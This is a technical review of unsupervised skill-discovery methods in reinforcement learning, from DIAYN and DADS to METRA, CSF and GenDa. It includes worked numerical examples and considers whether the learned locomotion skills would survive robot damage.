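Eysenbach and colleagues used two tasks to test a controller that chooses among pretrained skills. The half-cheetah had to jump over hurdles, and its controller chose a skill every 10 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints in a set order, with a reward only on reaching each one. Its controller chose a skill every 100 steps, so it made 10 decisions in a 1,000-step episode, where an ordinary policy would make 1,000. On both tasks the method beat VIME and two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic and TRPO, none of which started with pretrained skills.

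The ant result is encouraging because a controller can join several curved walks into a useful route, even though none of the ant's skills solved the running benchmark. The skills probably make exploration easier too, because an ant that picks skills at random will travel across the floor, while one that picks torques at random mostly twitches near its starting point and may never find the first waypoint.

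Switching skills in the middle of an episode may fail, because DIAYN keeps one label throughout each training episode. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained this way tended to "lock in" to their first skill even after the label changed. Their method, which combines DIAYN with a later one, avoids the problem by drawing new labels during each episode. The original skills did switch well enough for the hurdle and waypoint tasks. But locking in would be a serious fault in a robot that loses a motor in mid-stride, since the robot might be unable to change to a better gait until it had stopped and started again.

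### Imitating an expert

The third use needs a demonstration instead of a reward. Given the sequence of states that an expert passed through, without its actions, the program looks for the skill most likely to have produced them:

ẑ = arg max over z of ∏ₜ q(z | sₜ).

The program multiplies the discriminator's probabilities for each skill across all the states in the demonstration, and runs the skill with the largest product. For example, if a demonstration has three states and skill A gets a probability of 0.6 in each, its product is 0.216. If skill B gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, its product is 0.041. The program chooses A because B almost never visits the third state, which makes B's product small.

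Eysenbach and colleagues gave the half-cheetah four demonstrations to imitate. In their videos, it stands on its nose, stands upright and flips onto its back, but fails to do a handstand. The program can only retrieve a skill that already exists, so it is likely to fail when no skill in its collection resembles the demonstration.

The test with 600 trajectories used the simple control tasks, and it also gave evidence against learning the label distribution. The "experts" were DIAYN skills trained with a different random seed, so the agent was copying the kind of behaviour its own method tends to produce. A human demonstration could be much harder to match. In this test, an agent with 50 skills matched the demonstrations more closely than one with 5, and reducing the weight on entropy made the match slightly worse. The discriminator's score also predicted how close the imitation would be,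 so a user could reject an unpromising skill before running it. That prediction might fail on a damaged robot, because the discriminator learned which states each skill reaches with the original body.

### Choosing what the discriminator sees

The ant's observation had 111 numbers, so two skills could differ in many ways, few of which help with reaching waypoints. For the navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained a variant whose discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass. The meta-controller did better with these skills than with the ordinary ones. No other experiment in the paper used this variant.

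The restriction works by removing the reward for every other kind of difference. This discriminator can't distinguish a skill that hops the ant to a spot from one that crawls it there, but it can distinguish two skills that use exactly the same crawl to reach opposite corners. The skills may still vary in other respects, but the discriminator's part of the reward doesn't increase when they do.

This is a weak form of supervision. The researchers did not tell the ant where to go, but they chose the feature knowing that the later task was about position. Even the full observation depends on someone's decision about what to measure. According to the ant's manual, for example, it leaves out the ant's position on the floor by default. The choice can also affect comparisons between methods. *One After Another* (2022) gives DIAYN the same transformed state as its own method, so that neither has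 an advantage from its input.

The centre of mass could be the wrong feature to give the discriminator if the skills need to survive damage. An ant might learn to walk in eight directions but push off with the same leg every time, so a single failed motor would spoil all eight skills. A discriminator given only which feet are touching the ground would reward differences between gaits, but it would not reward travel.

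Researchers have since made this kind of steering more explicit. DUSDi, a 2024 method used as a baseline in *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025), rewards a skill for controlling chosen variables and penalises it for affecting the others. Cathomen and colleagues let the user split the state into parts and choose a learning method for each. They found DIAYN better for quantities with natural limits, such as a robot's orientation, and METRA, a later method, better for position, which has none. They also reward stable posture and penalise high torque and joint speed, so their skills are not purely unsupervised. *COLLIE* (2026) uses the term "guided skill discovery" for methods that build in prior knowledge, which can also come from expert trajectories or formulas for safety constraints.

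### The claim that random skills are robust

Eysenbach and colleagues write in their introduction that making distinguishable skills act as randomly as possible makes them more different from one another and makes each one "robust to perturbations". This is plausible for small disturbances, because an agent whose own random torques keep knocking it off course has to learn to recover, and may then recover from a light shove as well.

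The DIAYN paper does not test the claim. The main text reports no experiments with pushes, altered masses or motors, or damaged robots, and the appendices cover other topics. The paper does find that changing the random seed has little effect on the skills or their later use. This is evidence that training is repeatable, but it doesn't show what happens to a finished skill when the body or the floor changes.

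*DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy example motions, describes a simple, direct test of robustness. The experimenters pushed a humanoid's pelvis for 0.2 seconds mid-movement, then repeated the test with 10 newtons more force each time until it fell. The running policy withstood 720 newtons forwards and 300 sideways, and the walking policy withstood 240 and 300. Training had included no pushes, and *DeepMimic* suggests that random actions during training may explain much of this tolerance. This gives some support to the reasoning behind DIAYN's claim, but these policies were rewarded for copying a motion, and the paper did not isolate the effect of randomness. The pushes were also brief, whereas a dead motor is permanent damage.

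Eysenbach and Levine, two of DIAYN's creators, later proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) that training for reward plus entropy guarantees a minimum performance under a set of altered dynamics, and that this set is larger when the policy is more random. In one experiment, a robot trained this way learned many routes for pushing a puck to a goal, and often got around an obstacle that was added after training. A deterministic policy learned only one route and almost always hit the obstacle. In another experiment, the puck was moved partway through an episode, and only the agent with the largest entropy weight coped with the bigger displacements. All these agents were trained with a task reward, so the experiments did not test DIAYN skills.

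The theorem gives little assurance about a DIAYN ant with a dead motor. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a relatively large entropy weight. Their analysis sets it to 1 and DIAYN uses 0.1, but the rewards have different scales, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The guarantee also applies to a different reward from the one used in training, and only to dynamics under which the usual transitions remain reasonably likely. In a simulator without noise, a dead motor makes many of those transitions impossible. DIAYN rewards skills for being recognisable, so even a similar guarantee for its skills would not ensure that the damaged ant could still walk.

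## Why do these skills often move so little, and what do later methods change?

DIAYN taught the ant to walk in curves, but on the DeepMind Control hopper it produced eight motionless poses. Its reward does not favour either outcome, because it depends only on how confidently the discriminator identifies the skill. The discriminator can identify a skill perfectly even if the agent barely moves, and a skill can lose reward for entering unfamiliar states. Later methods address one or both of these problems, mostly without adding a task reward.

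### Four centimetres are enough

Suppose a robot has two equally likely skills, each of which keeps it near a particular spot. The robot wobbles around that spot with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and an ideal discriminator sees its position. When the robot is exactly on its skill's spot, the reward depends on the gap between the two spots as follows.

| Gap between the skills | Probability of the true skill | Reward (nats) |
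|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.622 | 0.219 |
| 2 cm | 0.881 | 0.566 |
| 4 cm | 0.9997 | 0.6928 |
| 10 m | 1.0000 | 0.6931 |

Moving the skills from 4 centimetres to 10 metres apart adds only 0.0003 nats to the reward, which is already almost at its maximum of log 2. The agent therefore has almost no reason to move them farther apart.

Better training of the discriminator would not help, because the problem is mutual information itself. Park and colleagues note in their paper on controllability that I(S; Z) = I(f(S); Z) for any invertible function f, so making every distance in the room a hundred times larger would not change the mutual information between skill and position. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) attribute this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence that defines mutual information, which compares probabilities and ignores the distance between states.

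Skills can still travel under this ceiling. Random actions push skills apart, as they did in the two-dimensional box, and more skills need more room. But a legged robot can find that room in its poses, without going anywhere. If each of the ant's eight hinges can be either bent or straight, the ant has 256 poses, more than enough for DIAYN's 50 skills. If the discriminator receives only the ant's position, pose can no longer distinguish the skills, though they can still stop a short distance from the start.

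The same thing happened with a robot arm in Park and colleagues' experiments. DIAYN's skills moved the gripper in various ways without interacting with the object in front of the arm, because moving the gripper was easier to learn and already made the skills distinguishable.

### The penalty for going somewhere new

The second fault appears during training. Suppose an agent has 64 skills and, in a familiar room, its discriminator gives the true label a probability of 0.5. The reward is then log(0.5 × 64) = 3.47. In a room the agent has never visited, the discriminator may give all 64 labels equal probability, which reduces the reward to zero, or confidently predict the wrong label, which makes it negative. The agent therefore learns to avoid the new room, although a skill that always went there would soon be the easiest to recognise.

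Gregor and colleagues had already encountered this problem in Variational Intrinsic Control. In *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration*, Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) call it pessimistic exploration and explain it by distinguishing two reasons why a discriminator's prediction may be uncertain. Several skills may visit the same state, in which case the reward should be low. Or the discriminator may have too few examples from that state, in which case another visit would help. DIAYN's reward is equally low in both cases.

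Their remedy, DISDAIN (discriminator disagreement intrinsic reward), trains N discriminators that start from different random weights. In states with plenty of data they come to agree, and in new states they usually don't. The agent receives a bonus for the disagreement:

r_DISDAIN = H[(1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(· | s)] − (1/N) Σᵢ H[qᵢ(· | s)].

The bonus is the entropy of the discriminators' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose there are two skills, and one discriminator gives skill A a probability of 0.9 while another gives skill B 0.9. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 0.693, and each discriminator's own entropy is 0.325, so the bonus is 0.368. If both discriminators predict an even split, the entropy of the average is again 0.693, but so is each discriminator's own entropy, and the bonus is zero. The bonus therefore rewards uncertainty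 that comes from a lack of data, but not uncertainty that comes from real overlap between skills. Strouse and colleagues derive it as the information the discriminators would be expected to gain from seeing the true label. The program multiplies the bonus by an adjustable weight and adds it to the usual reward, which is computed from the average prediction.

Strouse and colleagues tested the bonus on a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, of which the agent could reach 103 in an episode of 20 steps. They gave the agent 128 labels. They measured the number of skills learned as 2 to the power of the average reward in bits, so an average of 5 bits counts as 32 skills. This measure falls when the discriminator confuses skills, unlike the effective number that Eysenbach and colleagues used to study label frequencies. Without a bonus, the agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first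 room. With DISDAIN, they learned about three times as many and explored all four rooms, and the best runs reached about 90. These results come from the best 10 of 20 runs. Training several discriminators without giving the agent the bonus helped only a little.

A simpler bonus that counts visits to each cell did about as well as DISDAIN on the grid. Counting is impractical when the states are video-game images, so on 57 Atari games DISDAIN was compared with random network distillation, a widely used novelty bonus. Random network distillation gave almost no benefit at any weight, while DISDAIN increased the number of skills across the games and slowed learning only modestly. An agent that switched between DISDAIN's skills at random also tended to collect more game points, which suggests the extra skills were somewhat useful.

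The baseline in these experiments gave its reward only at the final state and had no bonus for random actions, so DIAYN may explore somewhat better than the baseline did. DISDAIN also does not raise the ceiling on the skill reward. Its bonus fades as the discriminators come to agree, and an ant with 50 recognisable poses would then have no further reason to walk. This hardly mattered on the grid, because the agent had more labels than cells and could use them all only by spreading out.

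### DADS and predictable skills

DADS, which Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, introduced, also maximises mutual information but applies it to single steps. Its objective is

I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z),

where S is the current state and S′ the next one. The first term is high when the skills together produce many different changes from the same state. The second is low when an observer who knows the skill can predict the change.

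The true probability of the next state under a skill depends on unknown physics, so DADS trains a network, q(s′ | s, z), to predict it. Sharma and colleagues call this network *skill-dynamics*. Replacing the true probability with q in the numerator of the objective gives a lower bound, by the same argument as for DIAYN's discriminator:

I(S′; Z | S) ≥ E[log q(s′ | s, z) − log p(s′ | s)].

The remaining term, p(s′ | s), is the probability of the next state when the skill is unknown. DADS approximates it by drawing L random labels and averaging the network's predictions for them. The reward is then

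r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / Σᵢ q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ] + log L.

A skill gets a positive reward only if it is both predictable and different from the others. Suppose the ant moves 10 centimetres east, and the network gives this step a probability density of 4 under the current label and an average of 0.5 under the random labels. The reward is log(4/0.5) = 2.08. If every skill would have moved the ant the same way, both densities are 4 and the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if the skill is so erratic that the density under its own label is only 0.5.

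With the approximation in the denominator, the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, but DADS can keep rewarding a skill for moving where the exact objective would not. Suppose an ant is far to the east, where only one skill ever goes. The state alone then identifies the skill, so the next step adds no information and the exact objective gives no reward. DADS still compares that step with what randomly chosen skills would have done there.

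Sharma and colleagues trained DADS on the half-cheetah, ant and humanoid. The half-cheetah ran forwards and backwards with several gaits but did not learn to flip, presumably because the landings are hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over, and the humanoid learned to walk stably. DADS can also use continuous labels. When the label was two-dimensional, the direction of the ant's path changed smoothly with it, and the paths were more varied than those of 20 separate skills.

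In most of the ant experiments, the network predicted only the ant's position on the floor, and DIAYN's discriminator was limited to the same information. Even so, an ant repeating one DIAYN skill ended up in widely different places, while DADS skills were much more consistent. A discriminator can still identify skills that vary this much as long as the areas they cover don't overlap, but a planner can't use them because planning requires predicting where each skill will lead.

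### Planning with skills instead of torques

The prediction network lets DADS handle a new task without further training. The agent imagines the results of various sequences of skills, scores them with the task reward and carries out the best beginning. In more detail, the planner works as follows:

1. It keeps a normal distribution for each label in a short sequence, and samples many sequences from these distributions.
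2. It uses the prediction network to simulate each sequence from the current state, holding every label for a fixed number of steps.
3. It computes the task reward r_k of each simulated journey.
4. It moves the centre of each distribution to a weighted average of the sampled labels, with weights proportional to exp(γ r_k), and repeats from step 1 a few times.
5. It runs the first skill on the robot, observes the new state and plans again.

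For example, if two sampled plans have rewards of −2 and −4 and γ is 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If their first labels are 0.9 and −0.5, the new centre is about 0.73, much closer to the better plan's label. If each label is held for ten steps, the planner could plan 100 steps ahead by choosing only ten labels.

On an ant that had to reach goals up to 15 metres away along each axis, this planner did better than an established method that predicts the effect of every torque, even when that method had trained on the test goal. Sharma and colleagues also compared the planner with an agent trained by soft actor-critic to reach goals within 10 metres along each axis. Beyond that range, the agent got abruptly worse, while the planner declined gradually. When the reward came only on arrival, the soft actor-critic agent failed completely, but for goals up to roughly 20 metres away the planner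 did about as well as it had with continuous feedback.

Sharma and colleagues then replaced the planner with a trained meta-controller, like the one in the DIAYN paper. After about 200,000 extra samples per goal, it could combine DADS skills to reach a goal, but it could not do so with DIAYN skills. They attribute this failure to the inconsistency of the DIAYN skills. That is plausible, but Eysenbach and colleagues did get an ant through a series of waypoints with similarly restricted skills, so the failure may depend on the navigation task.

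### Guessing the skill or predicting the state

DIAYN and DADS use opposite forms of the same identity for mutual information, and their approximations behave differently. DIAYN starts from H(Z) − H(Z | S) and learns to guess the skill from the state. DADS applies H(S) − H(S | Z) to single steps and learns to predict the state from the skill.

Guessing the skill from the state is easier than predicting the state. A discriminator for 50 skills outputs only 50 probabilities, even if the state is a camera image, while a model that predicts the image must predict every pixel. Park and colleagues left DADS out of their image experiments because of the computation it required. But the predictive form contains the entropy of the states, H(S), so an algorithm can reward variety directly. In DIAYN's form, H(Z) is fixed, and variety appears only as a side effect of making the skills recognisable.

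CIC, the 2022 method whose benchmark results were discussed earlier, tries to get the best of both. It learns features of states and labels by *contrastive learning*, which gives matching pairs high scores and mismatched pairs low ones. For features φ(s) and ψ(z), the contrastive score is

φ(s) · ψ(z) − log[(1/L) Σᵢ exp(φ(s) · ψ(zᵢ))],

where the labels zᵢ are random. The network has to pick the right label out of a line-up, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the state. CIC then rewards the agent for spreading out in the space of learned features, and estimates the entropy from the distances between sampled points. This adds a strong push for variety. But variety need not mean travel, since a robot can produce endless new combinations of joint angles. In Park and colleagues' comparison, CIC still left large parts of the environments unexplored.

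### LSD and CSD: paying for distance

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery, or LSD (2022), changes the reward so that distance counts. The skill label z becomes a direction, and a learned function φ maps each state to a point in a space with the same number of dimensions as the label. As Park and colleagues set it out, the objective is to maximise

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

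The dot product is large when the step from s to s′ moves the mapped point a long way in the direction z. Without the constraint, the network could multiply all its outputs by 1,000 and get a large dot product even if the robot had barely moved.

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward is (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z. For example, let φ return the ant's position in metres, and let z point east. Suppose a DIAYN agent with two skills behaves the same way, and its skill can be identified perfectly from every state. The totals over 200 steps are as follows.

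| Behaviour under the "east" label | LSD total | DIAYN total |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 5 cm east and stay there | 0.05 | 139 |
| Walk 1 m east | 1 | 139 |
| Walk 10 m east | 10 | 139 |
| Walk 10 m east and come back | 0 | 139 |

The units differ, so values can only be compared within a column. The four behaviours score equally under DIAYN. Under LSD, the 10-metre walk scores 200 times as high as the lean, and walking further always increases the score.

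LSD's weakness is that its constraint uses the ordinary straight-line distance between states. This distance treats all the numbers in the state alike, so the result depends on whether a position is in metres or centimetres, and a change in a joint can count as much as a change in location. With the robot arm, LSD did no better than DIAYN at finding the object, because it could meet its objective by moving the gripper a long way.

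Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD) keeps LSD's reward but replaces the straight-line distance with a learned one. A second network predicts the next state s′ as a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), based on what the current skills usually do. The distance between s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)),

which is large when the step would be a surprise. Suppose the gripper's steps vary with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and the object's with 0.1 centimetres. A deviation of 1 centimetre then counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object. The agent has good reason to learn to push the object. Once it does so often, the object's standard deviation grows, the distance shrinks, and the agent gains more from something else it can't yet do. Changing the units has no effect, since the covariance changes with them.

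This d is not a true distance, since it isn't symmetric, for instance. Park and colleagues prove that this does no harm, because imposing the constraint with any non-negative function has the same effect as using a proper distance-like function that is never larger than the original. They report that CSD was the first purely unsupervised method to learn varied ways of moving the object in this environment.

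### METRA counts steps

METRA measures the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other, called the *temporal distance*. This depends on the robot and its surroundings, not on how the state is represented, so it is meaningful even when the states are camera images.

METRA first replaces mutual information with the *Wasserstein dependency measure*. Both measures compare the actual pairing of states and labels, p(s, z), with a random pairing, p(s)p(z), but mutual information uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the new measure uses the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A standard theorem rewrites this as a search for a function f(s, z) that scores actual pairs as far above random pairs as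 possible on average, provided f differs between any two points by at most the distance between them.

Park and colleagues simplify this in three steps. They let f be a dot product of a function of the state and a function of the label, consider only the last state of the episode, and use the label itself as its own function. If the labels average to zero, what remains is

maximise E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair of adjacent states.

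The reward has the same form as LSD's. The constraint applies to single steps, but it also limits longer journeys. If no step can move the mapped point by more than 1, k steps can't move it by more than k. An ant that can reach a leaning pose in 3 steps can therefore earn at most 3 from leaning, even if it holds the pose for the rest of a 200-step episode. An ant that walks to a place 150 steps away can earn up to 150.

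Training alternates between improving φ, with an adjustable penalty for breaking the constraint, and improving the policy with soft actor-critic. Because φ has few dimensions, they end up representing whatever takes longest to change. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most, and prove that a simplified version of METRA is equivalent to it. For the ant and the humanoid with two-dimensional labels, φ learned to track position on the floor. To reach a goal state g, the user can set z to the direction of φ(g) − φ(s), with no further training.

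Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated environments, with eight seeds for most comparisons. They measured coverage for moving robots by running 48 randomly chosen skills and counting the one-by-one squares of floor the robot visited, or intervals of track for the half-cheetah. METRA had the best coverage in most environments and was the only method that learned to move the quadruped and the humanoid from 64-by-64-pixel images.

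Those robots received information about their location: the ant's 29-number state included its position, and the researchers coloured the floor in the image tasks so that its appearance changed with location. Without such information, φ could not track position and the reward could hardly favour travel. The comparison with DIAYN is still fair because both methods received the same input, but a real robot would need some way to measure its location.

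METRA has another limitation that matters for legged robots. Temporal distance can depend on direction, but the distance between two mapped points is the same both ways, so it is limited by the shorter temporal distance. If an ant can flip onto its back in 10 steps but can never get up again, the limit is 10, and flipping can't bring much reward. This bias may be useful for walking, but it means METRA doesn't reward rare or difficult behaviour in general.

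### Is it still mutual information?

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues accept that METRA works well but argue that the Wasserstein distance is not needed to explain why. MISL stands for mutual information skill learning. Eysenbach, who led the work on DIAYN, is a coauthor of the paper.

Zheng and colleagues first argue that METRA does not enforce its constraint on every step. In theory, no single step may move the mapped point by more than 1, but the algorithm uses one penalty weight for all steps, so it controls only the average squared distance. They prove that the best φ makes this average exactly 1. After training METRA on the ant for 20 million steps, they measured an average of 0.9884 over 10,000 sampled steps, with individual values scattered widely around it. Some steps therefore broke the limit that makes φ a measure of temporal distance.

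With the constraint in this weaker form, METRA's way of learning φ closely resembles contrastive learning. Writing Δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the mutual information between the label and a step satisfies

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[Δ · z] − E[log E_z′ exp(Δ · z′)],

where z′ is a random label. The first term is METRA's. For short steps, the second is approximately a constant multiple of ‖Δ‖², which is what METRA's penalty controls. When Zheng and colleagues trained φ directly on this bound and left the rest of METRA unchanged, the ant covered as much ground as before.

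The policy's reward is another matter. METRA rewards the policy with Δ · z alone and drops the second term. Suppose the labels are directions in a plane and a step points exactly along its label. The two possible rewards then grow very differently with the length of the step:

| Length of Δ | METRA's reward | Reward with the second term kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.06 |

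The full bound gives much less reward for each extra unit of length. Zheng and colleagues call the second term "anti-exploration". When they put it back into the reward, their method failed to discover skills on the ant. They interpret the shortened reward as a lower bound on I(S, S′; Z) − I(S, S′; Δ), known as an *information bottleneck*. This objective favours steps that reveal the label while keeping little other information about the states.

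*Contrastive successor features* (CSF) learns φ from the contrastive bound and uses METRA's reward for the policy. It also changes the critic to predict the total future Δ as a vector, which is possible because the reward is a dot product with z. The policy then chooses actions for which this vector points along z. CSF removes three of METRA's settings and adds one, a weight of 5 on the second term when training φ.

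Over ten seeds, CSF matched the best earlier methods in coverage on four of six environments. It did much better than METRA on a robot arm with objects, but worse on the quadruped. When the agent had to reach goals without further training, CSF did better on the ant and slightly worse on the quadruped, humanoid and kitchen tasks. When a trained controller chose the skills, CSF did better on the ant and worse on the quadruped.

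The reply convincingly explains how METRA learns φ. It supports DIAYN's objective less well, because the plain mutual-information reward failed in Zheng and colleagues' own test. Performance also collapsed when they replaced the dot product between Δ and z with other ways of scoring a step, although those are equally valid in a mutual-information bound. METRA and CSF both reward moving a long way in a chosen direction, which probably matters more than the name of the quantity they maximise.

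### Two objectives from 2026

A different group, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, found two problems that METRA and CSF have in common. One comes from the replay buffer, which stores each episode with the label the agent was following. While φ is still changing, the direction that meant east when the agent recorded an episode may mean north by the time the program reuses it. Their method, GenDa, therefore gives each stored episode a new label that describes where the agent actually went according to the current φ:

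z_new = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖.

It then trains φ with METRA's objective and this new label. Relabelling alone could lead to every episode getting the same direction, so an extra term keeps the directions in each batch spread out.

The other problem is that the skills depend on absolute position. A METRA policy trained only from the origin followed quite different paths for the same label when started elsewhere. GenDa hides position from the policy by replacing the state, s, with a compressed version, ℓ. It learns ℓ by maximising I(ℓ; s) − I(ℓ; φ(s)), so that ℓ keeps what φ leaves out. Since φ mostly records location, ℓ mostly records the body's posture and movement.

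The researchers then froze the skills and trained a controller to use them to reach goals. The success rates below are averages over four seeds. The dog is a simulated robot with 38 action dimensions.

| Robot and input | Start | METRA | CSF | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, state | Fixed | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, state | Random | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped, state | Fixed | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
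| Quadruped, state | Random | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Quadruped, images | Fixed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Humanoid, images | Fixed | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Dog, state | Fixed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

METRA clearly beats CSF on the quadruped with a fixed start, and the two are level on the humanoid with image input. CSF scored lower on the humanoid with state input, but its results varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.34) that the gap means little. With state input, both nearly always fail from random starting points, so wide coverage in training did not guarantee a reusable skill. GenDa's advantage is large, but the tasks are its creators' own, and the random starts target the weakness it was designed to fix. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that rewarding long journeys discourages the small, precise movements needed to handle objects.

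The 2026 method *COLLIE* adds human judgement to METRA, so it is not purely unsupervised. People label short stretches of behaviour as bad, neutral or good. For any state s, the program finds the nearest labelled example of each kind in the space of φ and computes a weight w(s) between 0 and 2, which is higher when the good examples are closer. The reward becomes

r = w(s) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

If a place is at distances of 3, 2 and 0.5 from the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, its weight is 1.70, so travel there earns 70% more reward than in METRA. Travel near bad examples earns almost nothing. The agent still has to travel to earn reward, but it has less reason to travel through places people consider dangerous or useless.

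### Longer journeys and a dead motor

None of the main experiments on DISDAIN, DADS, METRA, CSF or GenDa damages a robot's body. DISDAIN's tests involve no robot. GenDa's random starts and the new backgrounds in one of its image tests do not change the transition dynamics. Park, Rybkin and Levine state that METRA assumes fixed dynamics, and they leave changing dynamics to future work.

METRA's skills may be more useful than DIAYN's after an injury, because they carry the robot to different places, while a collection of poses is little help to a damaged robot that still has to walk. But METRA rewards skills for reaching different destinations, regardless of how they get there. With a two-dimensional label, Park and colleagues expect the ant to learn to run in all directions without covering every leg pose. Every run may therefore rely on the same motor, which is also a weakness of using a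 discriminator that sees only position. Using more labels, or separate ones instead of a continuous range, produces more variety, including backflips and static postures, but it is unknown whether it produces gaits that rely on different legs.

Damage also makes the learned networks out of date. A spot that was 100 steps away may now take 300 steps to reach or be unreachable, so φ no longer measures temporal distance correctly, and the label that used to lead to a goal may no longer do so. DADS has the same problem because its predictions describe the healthy body. Its planner observes the real state after every skill, so it could compensate for an ant that drifts slightly to one side, but it would do badly if a skill that the network predicts will carry the ant forward now makes it fall over.

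## Do the skills carry over to new tasks, new terrain and real robots?

When an undamaged robot gets a new task, each skill still does what it did in training, so success depends mainly on whether any of them suits the task. New terrain and the move from a simulator to a physical robot both change the dynamics, though usually less than a failed motor would.

### Three rooms and a missing skill

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove that skills which maximise mutual information do not, in general, include the best policy for every reward.

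Their proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. The shares add up to 1, so with three states every policy lies on a triangle, and each corner stands for spending all the time in one state. The environment usually rules out part of this triangle. The rest is a polygon, because an agent that can achieve two mixtures of states can also achieve any blend of them. A reward for being in certain states corresponds to a direction across the triangle, and the best policy is the point of the polygon farthest in that direction. At least one corner of the polygon is always among the best points, and every corner is best for some reward. A complete set of skills would therefore need one at each corner.

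Mutual information selects corners by a different rule. It equals the average divergence between each skill's distribution over states and the average distribution of all the skills:

I(S; Z) = E_z[KL(ρ(· | z) ‖ ρ)].

To maximise it, a method should use only the policies farthest from the average. For example, suppose an agent moves among rooms A, B and C using three actions. Each action sets the chances of being in each room next, regardless of the agent's current room.

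| Policy | Time in A | Time in B | Time in C | Divergence from the average of the first two (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.310 |
| Always action 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.310 |
| Always action 3 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.154 |

These policies are the three corners of the polygon. Using the first two equally often gives the highest possible mutual information, 0.310 nats. Using all three equally often gives only 0.237, so the best solution leaves out action 3. But if a later task rewards time spent in room C, always taking action 3 would earn 0.3 per step. Each of the learned skills earns only 0.1, so trying them all and keeping the best cannot match that.

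Under the theorem, the method can choose how often to use each skill, whereas DIAYN keeps its labels equally likely. Even with three equally likely labels, duplicating one of the first two skills gives 0.279 nats, which is more than including action 3 gives.

Eysenbach and colleagues also show that, barring exact ties, the number of distinct skills cannot exceed the number of states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so with 10 states and 4 actions there can be over a million corners but at most 10 skills. This count doesn't predict how many skills an ant will learn, because its joint angles are continuous.

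### The best place to start

The same geometry is more favourable for further training. The average of the skills is the point with the smallest maximum distance to any achievable policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the average is 45% of the time in A, 45% in B and 10% in C, and no policy is more than 0.310 nats away. An agent that started from action 3 would be 0.426 nats from each of the other two.

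Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting from a starting distribution ρ to a reward r as

cost(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of { best possible reward − E_ρ*[r] + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) },

where ρ* is the distribution after adaptation. The agent loses whatever reward it still fails to collect, and also pays for moving away from its starting point. If an adversary picks the reward after seeing the starting point, the average of the skills gives the lowest worst-case cost. An agent can start from this average by drawing a skill at random and running it.

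The theorem gives a reason to expect some benefit from pretraining, but its assumptions are strong. The agent must be able to move from one distribution over states to another in a single exact step. A real agent changes network weights instead, and has to gather data to learn how those changes affect the states it visits. The theorem also covers the worst reward, not a typical one, and assumes the dynamics stay fixed. A dead motor would change the shape of the polygon, so the old average might be a poor starting point.

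### The 2021 benchmark

*URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), compared eight kinds of reward-free pretraining on the same test. Each agent practised for up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task with a reward. The 12 tasks involved three simulated robots: a two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane, a quadruped and an arm. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

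Three of the eight methods, including DIAYN, learned skills. The others rewarded the agent for finding things it could not predict or for visiting varied states. The best methods scored between 40% and 70%, and no skill-based method had the best average score on any task. When agents received joint angles and velocities, most forms of pretraining worked about as well as starting from an untrained network. Pretraining was more useful when agents learned from camera images. Longer pretraining didn't reliably improve results, which stayed flat or got worse in 9 of 18 comparisons.

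These scores measure performance after further training, not the reuse of finished skills. According to *CIC*, the skill-based agents spent the first 4,000 steps, or four episodes, choosing a skill, and then fine-tuned the network for the remaining 96,000. Laskin and colleagues suspect that skill-based methods need a better fine-tuning method, so the benchmark may understate the value of the skills these agents learned.

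*CIC* also tests how much DIAYN's earlier success depended on episodes ending when the robot falls. On the original hopper, where episodes end this way, an agent given a constant reward of 1 per step got a higher task score than DIAYN. On the DeepMind Control hopper, where episodes have a fixed length, both scored close to zero. This suggests that DIAYN's good hopper scores came largely from the incentive to stay upright, which the constant reward also provides.

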